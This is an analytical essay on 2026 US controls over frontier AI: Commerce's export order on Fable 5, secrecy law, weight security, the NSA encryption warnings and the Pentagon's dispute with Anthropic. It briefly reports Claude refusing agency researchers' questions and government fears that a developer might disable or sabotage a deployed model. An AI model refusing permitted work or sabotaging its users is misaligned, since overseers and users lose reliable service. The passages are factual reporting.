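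A manufacturer can comply by checking the papers of the few dozen people who work on a design. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped a customer in Paris but not a foreign engineer in Boston, and even a passport would not have shown whether someone was a permanent resident. Many requests also came from other companies' software. The National Law Review explained that a sales platform or an automated coding tool could pass a foreign employee's question to the model without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service. Since any request might have broken the law, the only safe course was to refuse them all.

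The letter of June 26 dealt with this problem by exempting foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic itself (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic then had to check only a user's organisation, not their nationality.

### Is using a model an export?

The government's legal authority depended on what Anthropic was exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the export was the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

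Model weights fit the law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of the company's foreign staff and almost none of its users. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have kept the researchers needed to fix the problem from working on it.

A model's answers might also count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack, for example, could qualify. That might justify a control on dangerous answers. But to ban foreigners from asking Fable 5 anything, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, a claim Anthropic disputed.

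Access is the weakest basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and that the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access is not one. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights, design or source code. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But in a similar case under export law, giving a foreign national the runnable version of a program inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work out the source code from it.

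Lutnick also cited a regulation on military intelligence users, but it covers only a few countries, including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for a worldwide order. The House of Representatives had already passed the remote-access bill that the bureau supported in January 2026, which suggests that many of its members doubted that existing law covered remote access.

Not all export lawyers saw the suspension as an overreach. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that the system worked as designed. In this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, it is cautious to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it does not answer the objection that using a model may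 not be a transfer.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made a ruling on these questions much less likely.

### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had taken the more conventional approach. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to the list of controlled items. A developer would have needed a licence to place a copy in a data centre in many foreign countries. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Reddie notes that nobody can contain such a model after publication.

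This published rule set a numerical threshold and applied to every American developer. It would not have stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5, since they never receive the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 before enforcing it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a stricter control on two models from one company, without publishing a threshold.

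### The rules on nuclear know-how

American companies sharing civil nuclear technology with foreigners must follow Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. Part 810 is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without the energy secretary's authorisation. Before authorising such help, the secretary must find that it would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain the State Department's agreement, and consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

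The rules in Part 810 vary by country and by technology. Companies can share most reactor know-how with countries on a published list, including Britain and Japan, under a standing authorisation. They need specific permission to share it with other countries, including China. They also need specific permission to share enrichment or reprocessing technology with any country, because it can produce material for bombs. The regulations list what officials consider, such as whether the country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Public information is exempt.

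Like Lutnick's order, Part 810 applies to foreign nationals inside the United States. But a reactor company can read the Part 810 rules before it hires a foreign engineer, while Anthropic had no such rules to consult. Part 810 also includes a general authorisation for many foreign employees of licensed American plants. Other departments did not have to agree to Lutnick's order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

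The order was harsher than the nuclear rules in one respect, because it treated a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory alike. Its nearest nuclear parallel is the 1946 act's ban on foreign exchanges. The June 26 letter, which listed approved recipients and exempted foreign staff, was closer to Part 810.

The order also controlled something different from Part 810, which restricts knowledge of how to build and run nuclear plants. A foreigner who buys electricity from an American reactor learns nothing about its design, and most people who used Fable 5 likewise learned nothing about how it was built. The comparison doesn't hold for the few who might have got instructions for a cyberattack, since those instructions would themselves have been dangerous know-how. Lutnick's licence requirement named the two models but not the methods Anthropic had used to train them, which are the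 closest thing in AI to a reactor design.

### Precedent or exception?

Much about the episode suggests that it was a quarrel with one company. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that breaking with the company had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In chip policy, "is informed" letters often came before public rules, but by early December 2026 no public rule on models had followed. The November remote-access rule gave the bureau a new power to send "is informed" letters, but that power concerned chips in data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

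Officials, however, spoke as if they might use the power again. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could force the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the formally voluntary path in Trump's June 2 executive order. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No law required Anthropic to get that approval.

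The order probably influenced companies beyond the one that received it. While the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release even without the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing.

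Members of Congress from both parties were uneasy, for different reasons. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to write a proper framework if the government wanted to switch models on and off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for much the same in an essay days before the letter arrived. He supported a government power to block dangerous models but wanted protection against political favouritism.

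No second such order appears to have become public by early December 2026. The letters are confidential, so a company could have received one and delayed an unreleased model without outsiders knowing. But the government could hardly have hidden an order against a model that millions of people were already using. The episode is a weak legal precedent because the order had a doubtful basis and the government withdrew it before a court had properly tested it. It matters more as a threat, since a company may not want to keep a new product offline for weeks to find out whether the government acted lawfully.

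On the day that Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. By then, the United States had met the marker for controlled know-how only partly and for only eighteen days, through an order covering two models from one company. In early December 2026, an American developer could again teach its training methods to foreign employees and sell access to its best model in most countries without a licence. By contrast, a reactor designer needs a general or specific authorisation to share its know-how with foreigners.

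## Was frontier AI research made secret, and by whom?

Lutnick's June order did not stop Anthropic from publishing how it had trained its models. A secrecy law like the one for atomic energy would have barred the company from sharing that information with anyone, including other Americans. Between 2020 and 2026, AI companies themselves made much frontier research secret, largely to protect their lead over competitors.

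### What American law can make secret

Most American state secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It lets an official classify information only if the information is owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the government. A training method that OpenAI's staff develop with investors' money does not qualify, however dangerous it might be. The order does cover work that a company does under a classified government contract, so an AI developer can have a few secret projects while the rest of its business stays outside the classification system.

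The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only once the inventor seeks a patent. The patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would do harm, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, and more than 5,000 were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who disobey risk two years in prison. An AI company can avoid this process by keeping its training methods as trade secrets and never applying for a patent.

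That leaves Restricted Data, the nuclear category that is secret from birth. Congress had passed no equivalent for AI by early December 2026.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The only court test of secrecy from birth came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, had asked freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about government secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months interviewing officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and reading public records, and worked out how he thought a hydrogen bomb was built. The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department objected to publication, and on March 8 the government asked a federal court to forbid it.

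The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, were less worried. The four physicists had reviewed a draft for the magazine and found that it contained errors and gave none of the sizes or proportions a builder would need. They thought any well-qualified research group would have the same ideas, and would then need a multibillion-dollar programme to use them. One of the four did fear that the article would make the bomb seem less mysterious and so encourage someone to try building one.

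The ban lasted about half a year. DeVolpi and colleagues call it the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. In September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

Warren's preliminary injunction was provisional and does not bind other courts, so it is still unclear whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's discovery secret. If Congress extended the rule to AI, the first company to challenge the law would raise that question again.

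### When a model could reveal a bomb design

Like Morland, a chatbot can combine public facts into something nobody has published. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had worked them out from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act makes communicating such data a crime if the person responsible intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also seek an injunction against anyone "about to" break the law, so the government may already be able to stop the release of a model that would reveal bomb designs.

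How the law applies could depend on whether the company publishes the model's weights. If it keeps them on its own servers and filters the model's answers, perhaps only an answer that got past the filter would be Restricted Data. If anyone can download the weights and extract the design, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information in them, and the company could not recall copies already downloaded.

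The argument depends heavily on the *Progressive* case. According to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government showed that the information could cause it. If another court made the same assumption, a company's public warnings about nuclear misuse could count against it, which would give companies a reason to stop issuing them. A company that tested its model and blocked dangerous answers would have a better defence than the magazine did.

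Testing is difficult, though, because a company without access to Restricted Data cannot know exactly which facts are secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons stockpile, to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, and it was right about 96% of the time in early tests.

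All of this concerns nuclear knowledge that a model might contain. A company could publish complete instructions for training a frontier model without revealing any Restricted Data.

### The companies stop publishing

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design, training data, training method and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

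Google had published the transformer design that frontier AI models use. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get.

Companies also began to hide part of what their models wrote. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem in writing before it answered, but users saw only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, since a rival could have trained a model on the full text. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper on how it was trained, so OpenAI's secrecy kept the general method from rivals only briefly.

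American rules on frontier AI, such as Biden's reporting order and California's 2025 law, mostly required more disclosure, but officials kept their own tests secret. The National Security Agency uses a classified threshold to decide which models Trump's June 2026 order covers, and the White House later decided not to publish its framework for assessing those models' cybersecurity risks. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* raises the objection that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. The columnist thought that the government had little to hide yet, and that anything it learned about cyberattacks might be worth keeping private. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the tests, but companies can still publish their own research.

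### Guarding the weights

A company that stops publishing papers can still lose everything if someone copies its model weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*, each of which should stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
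| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and require government help.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the company's network. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of model weights. Anthropic designed the standard to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels.

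Each company writes these standards and can change them. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, could require its contractors to protect secret information. AI companies could decline the security help that the federal government offered in 2026, and no federal law set minimum security for model weights.

Some know-how got out anyway. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model, someone posted the weights online. Two senators complained to Meta in a letter, but the weights stayed in circulation, and Meta itself published the weights of its next model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres while setting up a company in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese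 laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to ask Claude more than 16 million questions and train their own models on the answers.

### Company secrets and state secrets

| | Company secrecy | Nuclear secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | To stay ahead of competitors, and to prevent misuse | To keep a weapon from other states |
| **Reach** | Employees, contractors and thieves | Everyone, including people who make the discovery independently |
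| **Penalty** | Dismissal and lawsuits; up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it benefits a foreign government | Up to life in prison, and under the 1946 act possibly death |
| **Leakage** | Staff change employers, and customers can train models on a product's answers | Guards and clearances make leaks harder, but spies still succeed |
| **Accountability** | Mainly to the company's board | To the president and committees of Congress |

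Trade secrecy and nuclear secrecy differ most in what they cover. American trade-secret law lets people publish a competitor's method if they work it out for themselves, but a physicist who works out a bomb design alone may not publish it. A company can also give up its own secret at any time, as Meta did with its later models, whereas only the government can release Restricted Data.

Nuclear secrecy did not prevent leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a copy of it. AI companies probably leak more, because their researchers move freely between competitors and take what they know with them. California, where most of the American companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

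Company secrecy is also harder for outsiders to check. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of its technology. The New York Times reported more than a year later that OpenAI's executives had told their staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

### From the physicists' silence to the state's

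Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals is the closest precedent for secrecy in frontier AI research, because it also began outside the government. In 1936, before anyone had discovered fission, Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Quist describes how the physicists made withholding papers acceptable to scientists whose careers depended on publishing. Journals would eventually print a withheld paper with its original date, so the author still got credit for the discovery. In the meantime, the committee that reviewed fission papers sent sensitive ones to a few researchers. One withheld paper, by Louis Turner of Princeton, described how to make plutonium in a reactor and might have shown German scientists an easier route to a bomb.

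The state took control of nuclear secrecy within months. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee became part of a new defence research body led by civilian scientists. By August that body had adopted the Army's and Navy's rules for classified information, and it required security clearances for key staff and secrecy pledges from chief investigators. Quist thinks that working under wartime secrecy made similar peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists.

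The physicists' voluntary silence helped prepare them for state secrecy, but it did not give the government power over their work. The government got that power because it paid for the research and the country was preparing for war. AI companies were still mostly privately funded in 2026. They were also hiding their methods from one another, so sharing sensitive results within a trusted group, as the physicists had done, would have defeated the purpose of most of their secrecy.

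### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Events in late 2026 more closely resembled those of 1940. On November 30, Anthropic published theoretical work, done with unreleased Claude models, on mathematical problems behind some new encryption methods. These methods use structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and should resist attacks by future quantum computers. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* quotes Anthropic's assurance that the results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems".

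Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. The agency urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a separate statement with two other government offices, it said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. CNA reported that the White House repeated that assessment on December 3, after meeting the companies that had signed its AI accord, but did not name the discoveries.

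The discoveries behind the NSA's warning were probably not the ones that Anthropic had published. A Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, cites a US official who said the warning concerned a different discovery. The agency's advice supports this, because Anthropic's paper was about the newer kind of encryption, and the NSA would hardly have urged people to switch quickly to methods it was worried about. According to the Financial Times, as summarized in Techkoll's *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026), the warning followed breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had not compromised RSA-2048, a widely used older standard. The exact weakness was still secret in early December. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials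 or companies had briefed his firm and wrote that "we can't give you all the details yet", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) describes a milder request, either to pause the research or to restrict it to small teams, and notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. Neither report establishes that officials asked anyone to withhold a finished paper.

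The companies may also have stayed silent for an ordinary reason. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after others have had time to fix it, and the NSA used the usual term for this, "responsibly disclose". If the companies were following this practice, they could publish later. If the request was real and they agreed to it, the arrangement would resemble the physicists' committee of 1940, except that this time the government asked for it.

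By early December 2026, the United States had not met the secrecy marker. No law made private AI research secret, and no official is known to have classified a company's results or barred their publication. The answer would change to "partly" if the NSA turned out to have given the companies an order they could not refuse. Joint work with the agency could also make some research secret without a new law, because officials can classify what a company produces for the government.

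## Were AI firms used like the contractors of the Atomic Energy Commission?

The US government can classify work that it pays for, and by 2025 it was paying four of the leading American AI developers. Private companies also did much of the work on the atomic bomb, so the comparison depends less on whether contracts existed than on their terms: who owned the plant and its product, who carried the risk, and who decided what the work was for.

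### A dollar for Hanford

The Manhattan Project hired companies and universities to run plants and laboratories that the government owned. The Atomic Energy Commission kept this system of "government-owned, contractor-operated" sites when it took over in 1947.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, though it did not want the job. In October 1942 it agreed to help design a smaller plant without knowing what the plant was for, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a reprint of a wartime document by the government and DuPont. When officials explained the purpose a month later, DuPont stressed that it had no experience in the field and suggested that they first compare other routes to a bomb. The officials did so, then asked again and insisted, and DuPont signed that December.

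DuPont had reason to hesitate. The government wanted about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound in total. The memorandum also warned that if the cooling water failed for a few seconds, a reactor could burst and release a deadly radioactive cloud. The government therefore promised to cover the company's losses and liabilities. President Roosevelt initialled a letter accepting responsibility for the unusual hazards, according to a passage, apparently from General Groves's memoir, in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*.

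The contract repaid DuPont's costs and added a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* explains that its leaders refused to profit from the Second. DuPont insisted on complete control of the engineering at Hanford, but the government decided the site's purpose and took all the plutonium and any patents.

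In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a company to replace it. It left the following year, despite a plea from the secretary of war, and General Electric took over. Production could continue because the reactors belonged to the government. In 1950 the commission persuaded DuPont to build another plant, for the hydrogen bomb programme. TIME's *how to make a buck* reported that the terms were the same, including the one-dollar fee.

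Union Carbide had a more ordinary arrangement. It earned a fee for running the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and stayed for decades. It also brought its own expertise. Y-12's *A look back at Union Carbide’s [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012) records that one of its businesses learned in 1939 to recover uranium as a by-product of vanadium. Union Carbide's later development work led to new plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah, Kentucky, that supplied the enrichment process. But the company did not own the Oak Ridge plant and could not sell the enriched uranium to anyone else.

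### What the Pentagon bought

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion by the end of that year, so the share is easy to work out:

$200 million ÷ $20 billion = 1%

The Pentagon's $200 million award to OpenAI was a ceiling, and the Pentagon could spend less. The government would have needed to make about fifty awards of that size a year to supply half of OpenAI's revenue, whereas it paid for everything at Hanford.

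The intelligence agencies and the armed forces had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms allowed the agencies and the armed forces to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks.

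The national laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project also bought AI from private companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three weapons laboratories. This reversed the arrangement at Oak Ridge, because the government supplied the machine and the company owned the model.

In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a dollar, and OpenAI made a similar offer to federal agencies. DuPont had also charged the government only a dollar, because it feared accusations of war profiteering. The AI companies were presumably trying to win customers.

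| | DuPont at Hanford | An AI company supplying the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant** | The government owned the site and the reactors | The company and its cloud partners own or rent the data centres that train the model |
| **Product** | The government took all of it | The company owns the model and sells access to many customers |
| **Patents and methods** | The government | The company |
| **Liability** | The government covered losses and accidents | The company, except where a contract provides otherwise |
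| **Purpose** | The government set it | The company builds for a general market and sets terms of use |
| **Money** | All costs, plus one dollar | A small share of revenue |

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The most serious dispute between the government and an AI company in this period was over the right to set terms of use. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude before the model could go on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on military use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

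Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company said AI made things possible that existing law did not anticipate. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

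In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to use weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about what the military would do than about who had the right to decide. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that, but the court described Anthropic's remark as part of an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

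On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions.

### The threat to compel a supplier

The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their models. Hegseth's threat to apply it to Anthropic went much further and came closer to the arrangement at Hanford, since the company would have kept its shareholders while working on the government's terms. The threat was also hard to reconcile with his other one because, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, applying the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger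 to it.

The act let officials put government orders first, but it was unclear whether they could also use it to rewrite a software company's terms. Even if they could, the model might still have refused some tasks because of its training. To change that, the government would have had to make Anthropic train a different model.

The administration never carried out this threat. A government has less reason to force an unwilling supplier to work when it can buy a similar product elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. Groves, by contrast, had told DuPont in 1942 that no other company could handle the plutonium project.

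### February 27 and its aftermath

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from selling computing power to Anthropic.

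Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. On March 5 a Pentagon memorandum gave military offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Many civilian agencies had already acted, including two that descend from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to authorise a Claude model, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders.

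The negotiations had not quite ended. On March 2 Michael described Anthropic in an internal memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

Rival companies accepted the Pentagon's wording. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it had accepted all lawful purposes, but that existing law, its contract and its own technical safeguards would prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. A clause that forbids a use protects better than one that relies on the law, mainly because the law could change or officials could interpret it differently.

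### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The courts ruled differently, mainly because the laws define the term differently.

One law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to ban defence contractors from all business with Anthropic.

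Lin did not think the evidence supported the alleged danger. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut off or change Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the company had worked with federal agencies for years with no recorded concern of this kind, and that the Pentagon could test each new model before using it. She issued a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

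The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to a risk from "any person". In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges decide how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

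The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. They thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

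The evidence looked weaker in the California case. Lin noted that the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The appeals court's point about training still holds, because a company that trains a model influences how it behaves even if the company has no access to it afterwards. DuPont had no such influence over how the plutonium it made was used.

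On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

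In the meantime, the California injunction blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. A defence contractor had to remove Claude only if a contracting officer told it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The remaining restriction was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced in February, but it still applied to companies that used Claude in their work for the military.

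### Coercion or a procurement quarrel?

On one view, the government tried to control a private company without buying it. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The size of the threat supports this view. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. The government could therefore harm Anthropic far more through the companies that sell to the military than by cancelling its own orders.

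The ruling could also affect other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. An AI company that expects this may drop its restrictions before anyone asks, in which case outsiders would never see a dispute.

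On the other view, the Pentagon was a customer that wanted a product without conditions and stopped buying when the seller refused. The appeals court accepted much of this, finding that the designation was a response to a rejected contract term rather than to Anthropic's public advocacy. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. The concern about uncertainty is reasonable, since armies need to know that their equipment will work.

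That explains why the Pentagon would end the contract, but not why it went further. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Changing suppliers did not require the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or a defence contractor to stop using it for civilian work. These broader measures are better described as punishment, as Lin found.

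The government was still far from controlling Anthropic. It did not ask for Claude's weights, a seat on the board or a say in Anthropic's research, and it took no shares. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and continued to release models, which the government still wanted. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. Anthropic signed the White House Accord alongside its competitors four days after the government won in the appeals court.

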